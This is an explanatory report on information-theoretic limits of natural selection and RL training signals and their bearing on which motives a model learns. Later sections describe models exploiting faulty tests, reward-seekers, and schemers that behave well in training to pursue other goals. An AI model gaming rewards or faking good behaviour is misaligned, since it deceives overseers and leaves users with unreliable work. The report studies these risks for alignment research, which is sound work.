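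*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) estimates how much meaningful DNA selection can maintain. If two parents have sixteen children and two survive to breed, selection provides 3 bits; the paper's estimate for mammals is roughly 1 bit. It then argues that every harmful mutation eventually causes one death, because a milder mutation spreads further before it kills anyone. With one copying error per hundred million DNA bases, 1 bit of selection could maintain only about a hundred million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

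Yudkowsky's simulation of a sexually reproducing population failed to reproduce the result of his calculation. Wei Dai rewrote the program and reported that the information the population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, enough for the entire human genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky then added a note asking readers not to cite the calculation.

Sexual recombination probably accounts for much of the discrepancy. MacKay (2002), in a draft of his textbook on information theory, models a genome as $G$ bits, each good or bad, with fitness equal to the number of good ones. The fitter half of the children become the next parents. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. When parents mix their genes, their children are on average as fit as they are, but vary by an amount of order $\sqrt G$. Keeping the better half therefore raises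 average fitness by about

$$0.62\,\sqrt{f(1-f)\,G}$$

per generation, where $f$ is the fraction of bits that are already good. For a genome of $10^8$ bits, half of them good, that is about 3,100 bits.

The thousands of bits that selection gains in MacKay's model by discarding half the children are a count of good sites. In the first generation, each site's chance of being good rises only from 50% to about 50.003%. If the sites are independent, the KL divergence from a random genome is then 0.28 bits. It grows much faster as the shifts accumulate. The model reaches a perfect genome in about 25,000 generations. By then it has gained 50 million good sites, or about 2,000 per generation on average, while the KL divergence has reached $10^8$ bits, or about 4,000 per generation.

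Worden calls the additive fitness function absurd. A protein's folding is not a sum over its DNA bases, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. But MacKay's selection uses only the ranking of the children, and ranking by a product of positive factors is the same as ranking by the sum of their logarithms, which weakens the objection about products. Interactions between genes are a more serious problem. When MacKay simulated a population whose fitness depended on pairs of bits, recombination was a disadvantage at first because it split up good pairs, though the sexual population eventually overtook the asexual one. His rate is a poor estimate for a whole organism, but it refutes the idea that all selection processes must obey a law of one bit per generation.

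Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They imagine running evolution many times with selection and many times without it, and measure the KL divergence $D$ between the two distributions of resulting populations. In each generation,

$$\Delta D \le k N \langle C\rangle.$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $\langle C\rangle$ is the average divergence that selection produces in the choice of a single parent, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The factor of $N$ appears because selection biases each of the many separate draws that make up the next generation.

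How close a population comes to this bound depends on how strong selection is. To guarantee that a single new variant takes over at once, selection must let only its carrier reproduce, which gains one bit of information per bit of cost. Very weak selection can gain up to $N$ bits per bit of cost. Under strong selection, most of the cost goes into determining the path the population takes, but only the population's final state counts towards the information gained. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden, whose models had no randomness, arrived at much tighter limits.

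They also simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes of equal effect, each with $Ns = 0.4$, so drift strongly affected every gene. Selection maintained only 0.088 bits per gene, which means the better variant was present about two-thirds of the time. Across all the genes, this added up to 88 bits and moved the trait far outside its random range. For a population with human-like numbers, their bound would allow $6\times10^8$ bits in a million generations, a tenth of the genome's maximum. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier changes.

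A finished genome gives little idea of how much selection went into it. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, consider a genome of five million sites in which every site affects the value of every other. Starting from a random genome, evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further change at a single site does harm. Counting two bits for each site that selection protects would then give ten million bits, although almost the whole sequence is still random.

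### The comparison with training

Humans are the usual example of selection producing the wrong goal. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on through its own offspring and by helping relatives. Few people want to maximise that, and many use contraception. People want food, sex, status and the company of their families, which tended to go with fitness in the environments where their ancestors lived. The argument is that if so much selection for one result produced minds that want other things, training could do the same.

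Counting the bits that distinguish one goal from another helps to explain the human case. Before contraception, wanting sex and wanting descendants led to about the same number of descendants, so selection had little basis for favouring one over the other. Early humans also couldn't want genetic fitness as such, because nobody had the concept. Language models do have the concept of reward, because they read about it in pretraining, so the human example is poor evidence that they won't come to want reward.

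Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, and others reply that training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Evolution selects genomes, which don't contain an adult's goals. A genome specifies how to build a brain that learns, and the goals form during the person's life. To make people want genetic fitness, evolution would have had to find a change in DNA that picked out a concept each brain must learn for itself. Gradient descent, however, adjusts the mind's own parameters. On this view, the genome corresponds to the network's design and the training program.

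This is a good reason not to estimate the chance of a misplaced goal from the human case, which is also a single example. But being able to adjust every parameter directly adds nothing to the reward signal. When two motives earn the same reward, which one the model learns still depends on the prior and the inductive bias.

The same accounting applies to training whichever side is right, provided that the shares describe how often repeated training runs would end with each motive. A motive that would otherwise emerge in one run in a thousand needs about 10 bits of discriminating information to reach even odds, and about 17 to reach 99%. As with Haldane's variant, the total is the same whether the bits come from a few decisive problems or thousands that each favour the motive slightly. How to describe the weight updates themselves as selection is still unsettled, and *Selection As Noisy Channel*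 leaves this as work in progress.

Training also has a counterpart to genetic drift. A training run samples a finite number of attempts, so a disposition that reward barely favours can spread or disappear by chance. The simulation by Hledík and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about applying this to a whole network, because noise that nearly hides selection on each part of a system may not hide it on the whole. Peck and Waxman's example also applies to training. Even if any small change to a trained network lowers its score, that doesn't show that the reward determined how the network works or what its goals are.

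Evolution's rates don't apply to training, so a limit of one bit per generation can't be used to estimate how much a single training step can change. Mutations arise blindly, and selection acts on them through births and deaths. Much of that selection goes to removing copying errors, which a network's weights don't suffer between updates. Gradient descent calculates a slope for every weight at once and combines all the changes in one network, which makes it more like MacKay's recombining population than his asexual one. Fine-tuning can also draw on abilities already built in pretraining, much as the moles' descendants could recover their eyes.

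## Counting the information in training signals

A limit that does apply to training has to come from the training signal itself. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was, and adding up these bits gives an upper limit on how much a model can learn from each stage of training.

### Rewards, comparisons and demonstrations

If a model passes a test with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average

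$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits}.$$

The average information per attempt is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At 1%, a pass provides 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure provides only 0.014 bits. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that passes 99% of the time also gets an average of only 0.08 bits per attempt.

The policy gradient turns this one verdict into a change to billions of weights, and one might expect so large an object to contain more information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI researcher John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines, gives a short proof that it doesn't. Let $R$ be the unknown reward function, $S$ the direction of weight change that makes an attempt more probable, and $A$ the advantage, meaning how much better than average the attempt scored. The update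 is $S$ multiplied by $A$. Given the training so far, $S$ depends only on the current weights and the random draws that produced the attempt, so it carries no information about $R$. Therefore

$$I(SA;R)\le I(S,A;R)=I(A;R\mid S)\le H(A).$$

The first step uses the data processing inequality, by which processing data can't add information about its source. The last step holds because no quantity carries more information than its entropy. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, the update carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits about the reward, however large the network is.

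Several attempts at the same problem usually carry less than one bit each. *sft v rl* (2025), a set of short proofs about fine-tuning, considers a problem with one correct answer. If $K$ attempts give $M$ different answers, then either one of the $M$ is correct or none is, so the verdicts together carry at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits. For 32 attempts the limit is 5.04 bits instead of 32. (Programs escape this tighter limit, since several different programs can all pass.)

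A preference comparison also has two possible results, so it carries at most 1 bit, and 0.47 bits if the judge's choice was already 90% predictable. Ranking four outputs carries at most $\log_2 24$, or 4.6 bits. Suppose people make 100,000 comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts their choices, and the reward model then scores ten million of the main model's attempts. The main model can still learn at most 100,000 bits from the comparisons about what people prefer. Anything more it learns from the scores is about the reward model, including the reward model's mistakes.

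The bits in a demonstration are harder to count because the number depends on what the information is about. *sft v rl* shows that, under some symmetry assumptions, one successful example carries $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits about which outputs succeed, where $\alpha$ is the chance that the model would have succeeded by itself. Demonstrating a solution that the model would find once in a thousand attempts therefore provides about 10 bits. Finding it without the demonstration would take the model a thousand attempts on average, at 0.0114 bits each, or 11.4 bits in total. The demonstration thus gives nearly the same information about success without the search. But a demonstration of 1,000 tokens might take 1,000 bits to memorise word for word, and most of those bits concern wording that doesn't affect whether the solution works.

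These figures do not hold for all reinforcement learning. For example, a separate pass-or-fail verdict on each of $T$ tokens can carry up to $T$ bits. Thinking Machines limits its claim to policy-gradient methods and notes that an algorithm that also learned to predict its surroundings could extract much more information from each episode (one complete attempt with its reward).

### The 320,000-bit estimate

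Schulman's best-known calculation concerns a run of RL on competition mathematics. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, and he allowed one bit per attempt:

$$10{,}000\times 32 = 320{,}000\ \text{bits},$$

which is 40 kilobytes. He made the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by RL on a base model. Its 10,400 training steps each used 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, which comes to 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits.

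Both totals are probably well above what the rewards delivered. An average of one bit per attempt requires a 50% pass rate on every problem and no overlap in the information from different attempts. If each problem had one correct answer, the limit for groups of attempts reduces the first total to about 50,000 bits and the second to about 1.4 million. Errors in the answer key would lower them further. A problem the model never solves provides no information, because every attempt gets the same score.

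Schulman found that RL could work while adjusting only a small set of added weights, and he used the estimate to explain why. Other evidence on whether the bit count predicts results like this is mixed. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models that were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the original RL-trained ones kept 84–97% of their accuracy, so the useful part of the change had a short description. But in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student report on one small model, Gernitis found that rewarding every token required no more trainable weights than rewarding only the final answer, although the bit count predicts that it should require more.

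### Pretraining and reinforcement learning per unit of computation

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord lowers this to about 11 bits for a model that knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. Thinking Machines puts the usual loss at about 1 bit per token. The total loss over a model's first pass through a dataset is an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise that dataset.

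Ord checked his figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, which he took to have about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ tokens of training text. He counted about 30 bits of storage per parameter, or 3 bits per token. This check is weaker than it looks, because Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network of that size could store only 0.2 bits per token.

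Ord had to guess the length of an RL episode, because the leading developers don't usually publish it. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. At more than 10,000 tokens per episode, a pass-or-fail reward carries less than 0.0001 bits per token. For longer agent tasks, Ord started from the 16 million tokens (input and output combined) that the evaluation organisation METR allowed OpenAI's o3 on each task in one of its test suites. He guessed that about a million output tokens would be enough, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

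By these figures, pretraining at 3 bits per token provides 30,000 to 3 million times as much information as reinforcement learning for the same computation. With the lower storage estimate of 0.2 bits per token, the ratio is 2,000 to 200,000. It depends mostly on episode length, so Ord's 2025 figures will quickly go out of date. An agent that wrote ten million tokens before its result was known would get less than a ten-millionth of a bit per token. Partial credit could provide more information, since a reward recorded as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

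In total, at 1 bit per token, $10^{13}$ tokens of pretraining carry about two million times as much information as the 5.3 million bits that Schulman allowed for R1-Zero. RL still plainly matters to what models can do, so influence on a model can't be proportional to bits received. To explain this, Ord hypothesizes that RL makes a model much better at the kinds of task it trains on, while the range of its knowledge comes from pretraining. His hypothesis is about skills, and motives needn't follow the same pattern. For example, the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied became much more responsive to a grader's supposed preferences during RL.

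### Pass rates and exploration

The information in each verdict depends on how often the model succeeds, so the comparison involves success rate as well as episode length. Suppose the answer to a question is a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and an untrained model guesses at random. Seeing the correct answer provides 16.6 bits, while learning only whether a guess was right provides about 0.00018 bits on average. In pretraining, each tenfold improvement tends to take about as much computation as the previous one. If the pass rate behaves similarly, a model trained from scratch on rewards would spend nearly all its time at pass rates where a verdict carries almost no information. This is why developers pretrain first and try to match problem difficulty to the model's ability.

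Seeing the correct answer gives a model at least as much information on average as learning from a reward whether its guess was right, because the answer also reveals whether the guess was right. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the correct one provides 1.49 bits on average, and learning whether the first answer is correct provides 1 bit. The inequality holds even when the model is right more than half the time. Seeing an answer that the model thought 90% likely provides only 0.15 bits, which is less than the reward's $H(0.9)$ of 0.47 bits, but the first number is for one particular outcome and the second is an average over both.

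Low pass rates also limit which motives a reward can favour. Suppose a coding model exploits a flaw in its tests once in 100,000 attempts. A run of 320,000 attempts will contain about three such cases, and the other attempts carry almost no information about whether exploiting the flaw is rewarded. If no such case occurs, the reward for exploiting the flaw has no effect, but if the three cases come early and earn a high reward, the behaviour may become common enough for the rest of the run to select it strongly.

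*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* compared the two kinds of signal in a small experiment, which trained small neural networks to memorise a random number between 1 and $N$. Networks that were shown the number learned it in 2 episodes for every $N$, while those that were told only whether their guess was right needed 19 episodes for $N=10$, 129 for $N=100$ and 599 for $N=500$. Guessing at random with no memory of earlier guesses takes $N$ tries on average, fewer than the networks needed in all three cases. The paper nevertheless fits a power law with an exponent of 0.89 to these results and interprets the exponent as a sign that the networks did slightly better than random search.

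The experiment does show how inefficient it is to search when nearly every guess is simply marked "wrong". Identifying one number out of 500 takes only 9 bits, which nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions could supply, but the first wrong guess supplies only 0.003 bits. The experiment also shows that networks may learn less from a more informative reward. When the reward depended on the distance from the target, which in principle reveals the number within a few guesses, the networks took 7,004 episodes at $N=10$ and failed to learn within 10,000 at the larger sizes. The write-up attributes this to networks settling for partial credit.

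These results are weak evidence about language models. The reported total is 60 runs, but three methods at three sizes with ten runs each would make 90. In a version with a billion-parameter language model, only 3 of 120 runs converged, which the write-up attributes to poor settings.

### Are the reward's bits better aimed?

Many people accept the arithmetic but deny that it makes RL weak. They argue that most of the bits in pretraining record details irrelevant to the task, such as whether somebody wrote "large" or "big". A reward carries few bits, but all of them concern whether the model succeeded.

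Gernitis trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each step, so correctness rewards supplied at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. Accuracy on mathematics problems that the model hadn't trained on rose from about 37.5% to 52%. Before training, the model could already solve about 53% of problems if it had four tries at each, so the reward mostly had to make it more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve.

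This supports the argument about aim but also shows its limit. A small number of bits is enough when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour, but not to teach a language from nothing, as people who make the argument readily admit.

A second piece of evidence offered for better aim is less convincing. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts gives a loss at every token, but no more information than policy-gradient training gets. The model wrote those attempts itself, so the only new information is which ones passed. Policy-gradient training receives the same verdicts and also uses the failures. Fine-tuning can therefore work less well, as it often does, even if more bits mean more learning.

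The bits select for reward, which limits their use in predicting goals. Selecting more accurately for passing tests does not separate motives that pass them equally often.

### Learners with limited computation

A more technical objection is that all these formulas come from Shannon's theory, which assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain the enemy's plans because a big enough computer could break the code, but they are worthless to anyone who can't break it.

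Their replacement measures how much better a limited predictor can do with some data than without it. If $\mathcal V$ is the set of prediction methods that the learner can use, the usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),$$

where each term is the lowest average loss that any method in $\mathcal V$ can reach, first without $X$ and then with it. Decoding a message raises this number, so usable information breaks the data processing inequality, which was the first step in Schulman's proof. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) makes the same distinction between delivered and usable information for answers that a machine can check, and measures the gap in extra calls to the checker.

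Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and divide the information in a dataset into structure and noise. They look for the program $P$, running within a time limit, that minimises the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to describe the data with its help:

$$|P| + \mathbb E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The length of the best program is the structural information, called epiplexity. The second term is whatever still looks random to a learner with that much time. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss.

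They tested the idea on rows of 64 black or white cells that change according to a fixed rule. Language models saw a starting row and had to predict the row after 48 steps. The starting row completely determines the result, so by Shannon's measure there is nothing left to learn once a model has seen it. With one rule, the models found the pattern almost at once. With another, they made no progress because the output looked random to them. With a third, the only one of the three with high epiplexity, they kept improving throughout training.

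The objection does undermine the comparison between pretraining and RL. Finzi and colleagues report that a typical dataset contains orders of magnitude less structural information than random information. Most of the $10^{13}$ bits in a large pretraining run are therefore details that no model of realistic size could have predicted, so Ord's ratio probably overstates how much more a model learns from pretraining than from RL.

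The limit on the information in rewards still holds, because it also follows from counting. If the base model, the training problems and the seed of the random-number generator are fixed, the final weights depend only on the sequence of rewards. There are at most $2^{320{,}000}$ possible sequences of 320,000 pass-or-fail rewards, so training can produce at most that many different networks, whatever the learner computes along the way.

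But we can infer very little from the ceiling about how far those networks may be from where they started. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules alone. Anyone with the code, the random seed and enough computers could reproduce it exactly, so by Shannon's measure its rewards contained no information beyond what the rules already implied. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to show that this measure leaves out the megabytes of useful chess knowledge in the trained network. Similarly, a few bits of reward could start a long learning process whose result is very different from the base model.

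### The model's own samples

The remaining objection is that the gradient direction, the other factor in the update, depends on every token the model wrote and so surely contains more than one bit. *sft v rl* answers this by comparing the gradient to a long, complicated lever and the reward to a small force pushing on it. The gradient determines which weights move, but only the reward carries information about what earns it.

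How an update uses the training signal also affects what the model becomes. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a program, exactly one passes, and the passing program has 100 tokens with about 1 bit of surprise each. The verdicts identify the passing program among the sixteen, which provides at most 4 bits. But the update makes all 100 bits of the program more likely, including the variable names and a joke in a comment. At least 96 of those bits come from the model's own random draws. With few attempts, incidental habits like that joke can spread by drift.

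The number of bits in the reward limits how much of a trained model's change from its base model the reward can account for, but the total change can be larger.

### How the bits divide between skill and motive

The ceiling covers everything that rewards can teach, so skill and motive have to share it. If $r$ is the sequence of rewards that a candidate model earns, $s$ its skill and $m$ its motive, then

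$$I(r;s)+I(r;m\mid s)=I(r;s,m)\le H(r).$$

The first term is the information that the rewards carry about skill, and the second is the information they add about motive once the skill is known. For $n$ pass-or-fail rewards, $H(r)$ is at most $n$ bits. The inequality limits the sum of the two terms but does not determine how that sum is divided between them.

Suppose that 1% of the problems in a run like Schulman's have faulty tests, and that on every other problem a model that wants to help behaves the same as one that wants the tests to pass. Then 3,200 of the 320,000 attempts can distinguish the two motives, and they carry at most 3,200 bits. If neither model notices that a test is wrong, both submit the same program, and that attempt doesn't distinguish them. If all the tests were perfect, no attempt would distinguish the motives, but the ceiling on the total information would still be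 320,000 bits.

Yet 3,200 bits would be far more than the roughly 17 needed to raise a motive's probability from 0.1% to 99%. Even if only one attempt in 10,000 fully distinguished the motives, the run would supply up to 32 bits. A small total therefore doesn't show that RL leaves a model's goals unchanged, unless the run is so short that the total is only a few bits. For runs of ordinary size, the result depends on how often different motives lead to different behaviour on the training problems, and on which motive the reward then favours.

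## Mathematical models of what reward leaves undecided

Under Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds of motivation A over motivation B by the likelihood ratio $P(\text{success}\mid A)/P(\text{success}\mid B)$. If A and B succeed equally often on every training problem, each ratio is 1, and even a million successes leave the odds unchanged. If A instead succeeds 51% of the time and B 50%, each success favours A by $\log_2(0.51/0.50)$, or about 0.029 bits, so 350 successes favour it by ten bits.

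Suppose 90% of a coding model's attempts before reinforcement learning come from ineffective reasoning that never passes the tests. Another 6% come from an aligned motivation and 4% from a misaligned one, and these attempts always pass. The two motivations lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Keeping only the successful attempts discards nine-tenths of the total, which is $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits of selection. The aligned motivation now drives 60% of the remaining attempts and the misaligned one 40%, the same three-to-two ratio as before.

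### Why a head start grows under policy gradient

Policy gradient training can change that ratio even though the rewards are tied. Geodesic's toy model treats a network as a mixture of motivations, each with an adjustable number $\theta_i$ called a logit. The share of attempts that motivation $i$ drives is its softmax,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}},$$

and following the gradient of average reward changes each logit at the rate

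$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Here $r_i$ is the average reward for attempts driven by motivation $i$, and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. The factor $p_i$ appears because a motivation that rarely drives an attempt is rarely rewarded. If the logits grew in proportion to $r_i-\bar r$ alone, the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded motivations would stay the same, as it does under Bayes' rule.

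In the example, $\bar r$ starts at 0.1, so both successful motivations beat the average by 0.9. The aligned logit rises at a rate of $0.06\times0.9=0.054$ and the misaligned one at $0.036$. The log of their ratio therefore grows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_M}=(1-\bar r)(p_A-p_M).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever the aligned motivation is ahead and some attempts still fail. Its lead therefore keeps growing, and the growth slows only as fewer attempts fail.

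Two quantities stay constant throughout, which makes it possible to calculate the split without a simulation. The sum of the three logits doesn't change, because the rates $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$ always add up to zero. And $e^{-\theta_M}-e^{-\theta_A}$ doesn't change, because both terms fall at the same rate when the rewards are equal. Starting from $\theta_i=\ln p_i$, the difference is $25-16.7=8.3$. Solving for the point at which a given share of attempts fails yields these splits between aligned and misaligned:

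| Attempts that fail | Bayes' rule | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (start) | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 50% | 60/40 | 69/31 |
| 10% | 60/40 | 82/18 |
| 1% | 60/40 | 92/8 |
| 0.1% | 60/40 | 97/3 |

At 1% failures, the KL divergence from the starting mixture is 3.6 bits under policy gradient and 3.2 bits under Bayes' rule. The extra 0.4 bits changed the balance between aligned and misaligned motives, even though the rewards did not distinguish between them. If the starting shares had been 4% aligned and 6% misaligned, the same training would have ended with an aligned-to-misaligned ratio of 8 to 92.

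In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved two general results about such mixtures. The weight of every component that earns less than the maximum reward falls to zero in the long run. Among the components that earn the maximum, the ratio of a more common component's weight to a less common one's strictly increases. The proof assumes that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps and changes only the mixture weights, so each component's behaviour stays fixed. They also built small language models that roughly satisfy these assumptions and trained them with RL.

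The reward alone would give a developer little sign of which motivation was becoming dominant. Geodesic ran its model from three starting points with different proportions of aligned and misaligned reasoning. Success on the training task rose in the same way in all three runs, but only the run that started with mostly aligned reasoning produced good behavior on the task outside training.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to real networks, because the effect depends on how the network stores its choices. A variant called natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities instead of the logits, which removes the factor $p_i$ and preserves the ratio. Real networks, with billions of shared weights, don't match either case exactly. In this report's terms, the advantage of a head start is therefore an inductive bias of the algorithm, added to whatever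 the prior contributed.

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting point, but they compute it on the model's text. Two motivations that produce the same text incur the same penalty, so it does nothing to stop one from overtaking the other, unless the difference shows up in the reasoning the model writes out. A penalty computed on the mixture of motivations would preserve the three-to-two ratio at the optimum, because it would multiply the probabilities of equally rewarded motivations by the same factor.

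### Chance and early discoveries

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. Suppose the two successful motivations each start at 5% and the model makes eight attempts per step. With probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, all eight fail and nothing changes. When exactly one succeeds, the motivation behind it is equally likely to be either of the two. Only that motivation's logit rises, which makes it more likely to drive the next success.

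Geodesic simulated many runs in which the two motivations started level. With exact gradients, they would have stayed level. With small groups and large steps, the runs scattered, and many ended close to one extreme or the other. Larger groups and smaller steps reduced the spread. Chance also determines the outcome in genetic drift, but here each chance shift toward one motivation makes another shift in the same direction more likely, which doesn't happen in drift.

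A behavior that starts out more common can even grow faster for a while than one with a higher reward. Geodesic gives the example of a model that can solve 80% of its tasks properly and could cheat successfully on all of them. Suppose that at the start 90% of its attempts fail, 9% are proper attempts with an average reward of 0.8, and 1% are cheating attempts with a reward of 1. The average reward is then 0.082, so the logit for proper work rises at $0.09\times0.718$, about seven times as fast as the logit for cheating, which rises at $0.01\times0.918$. Under Bayes' rule, cheating would have grown relative to proper work from the first step.

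This protection doesn't last in the toy model. Once the model nearly always works properly, the average reward is about 0.8, so proper work no longer has an advantage, but cheating still earns 0.2 more than the average. Cheating therefore slowly becomes more common and eventually takes over. Stopping training earlier would have avoided this, but in a run with small groups, a few lucky cheats near the beginning can make cheating take over much sooner.

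In experiments, real models behave similarly, though less regularly than in the equations. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested whether RL simply raises the earlier model's probabilities to a power $\alpha$ and rescales them. With $\alpha=2$, a 60/40 split would become 69/31. On puzzles in which the model chooses moves, RL did sharpen the earlier preferences on average, but the power law fitted only moderately well and the exponent varied a lot between positions. On harder puzzles, RL brought out some correct moves that the earlier model almost never chose, and also strengthened some wrong ones.

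*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that had to decide when to switch from their usual choice to an alternative. Before RL, they hedged roughly as a Bayesian would, given how reliable each rule had been in their training data. RL on outcomes made them more decisive and closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy. But when the alternative was rare enough in pretraining, RL strengthened the usual choice instead and could leave the model worse than before. When 1 in 23 decisions in the pretraining data used the alternative, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned to use it. How often RL had tried the alternative at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Whether the run as a whole had learned to use the alternative did predict it, as one would expect if early successes make later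 ones more likely.

Developers already plan around this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large language model to decline to guess when it doesn't have the answer. The starting model hardly ever declined, and RL can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs, so Reflection AI first fine-tuned it on examples of which about two-thirds were refusals to guess. For the RL stage, the company discarded questions on which all sixteen sampled responses earned the same reward. The same method would presumably work on a motivation that a developer could recognise and write examples of, though examples that look well-motivated may be consistent with several motives.

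### Motivations that reward can't penalise

The toy models take a list of motivations as given. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay by Mallen and Shlegeris, asks which motivations belong on it. The essay treats training as a process that spreads influence among a model's cognitive patterns, meaning any computations that affect its behaviour. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. The fittest motivations are therefore those that lead to the most strongly reinforced behaviour, whatever they are about. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their mixture as a clean special case of the behavioral selection model.

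Reward-seekers are among the fittest, because they aim at what causes training to reinforce them. Schemers, also among the fittest, want something beyond training, such as power or some state of the world years later, and behave well in training so that they keep their goal and can pursue it later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this. The third possibility is a patchwork of drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour in the situations that came up in training, though none of them is a plan to score well. For example, a drive to tidy code, a drive to satisfy visible tests and a dislike of error messages could together earn as much reward as a single-minded pursuit of it.

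The motivation the developer intended may be less fit than all three. If 1% of the tests are wrong and the model can identify them, a model whose goal is to help passes 99% of the time and a reward-seeker passes every time. The difference is 0.0145 bits per success, which adds up to ten bits over 690 successes, enough to cancel a prior of a thousand to one in favour of helping. Fixing the tests removes this penalty without imposing one on the reward-seeker, so even a perfect reward only makes the two equally fit.

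In the behavioural selection model, when patterns are equally fit, the prior determines which is more likely. The prior covers everything apart from fitness that affects a pattern's likelihood, including how common it was after pretraining and how easily gradient descent can build it. Mallen and Shlegeris treat the model as a starting point that leaves out some forces, such as developers who test an AI and retrain it if they dislike what they find.

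Exact ties are also an idealisation. A schemer that sometimes misjudges the situation and misbehaves during training loses reward. If this happens in one in a thousand attempts and those attempts earn nothing, each rewarded attempt favours an otherwise equal honest model by 0.0014 bits, which adds up to ten bits after about 7,000 rewarded attempts. Geodesic suggests that a similar effect may explain why current models have difficulty faking good behaviour consistently. When a single network has both an honest and a scheming motive for the same action, the honest motive may predict the rewarded action slightly better, and training may gradually assign the credit to it. A schemer skilled enough never to make such mistakes would not have this disadvantage.

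### Whether diverse training favours reward-seeking

The behavioural selection model doesn't predict which of the fittest motivations will win. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, offers a mathematical argument that the answer depends on how varied the training is. It sorts attempts into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on local skills for the task at hand. In a single environment, let $p$ be the share of reward-seeking attempts, and let $s_R$ and $s_L$ be the success rates of the two approaches. The average reward is $p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L$, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of reward-seeking is

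$$p(1-p)(s_R-s_L).$$

Reward-seeking grows when it works better than the local skill, but slowly while it is rare. Meanwhile, both skills improve with practice, each in proportion to how many attempts use it, and both can reach perfection. If the local skill reaches perfection first, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops growing, even though it is also a perfectly good strategy. In one environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and the local skill improves slowly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the local skill.

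Adding environments can favor reward-seeking because practice in one environment can help in another. A trick that is useful for only one kind of spreadsheet task must be learned from attempts at that task, while the habit of asking what a grader would check might help everywhere. With 100,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 environments, a skill that doesn't transfer gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice and one that transfers completely gets 100,000. In the model, reward-seeking dominates above a critical number of environments. This number is higher when reward-seeking is less likely at the start, and the relationship is approximately a power law. The result also held in simulations where environments varied and more similar ones shared more skill, as long as reward-seeking had an average advantage in skill and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

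The result depends mostly on those conditions. If reward-seeking both performs better and generalises better than its rival, it isn't surprising that more varied training favours it. The essay also assumes that local skills, learned on a task without reasoning about reward, don't help a model that does reason about reward, which it concedes is probably unrealistic. If reward-seekers did benefit from local skills, training would favour them more. But one reader pointed out that reasoning about reward has a downside, and that training shouldn't favour it if it only adds a step on top of the same local skills. The developer of Beam, for example, penalises some kinds of unnecessary content.

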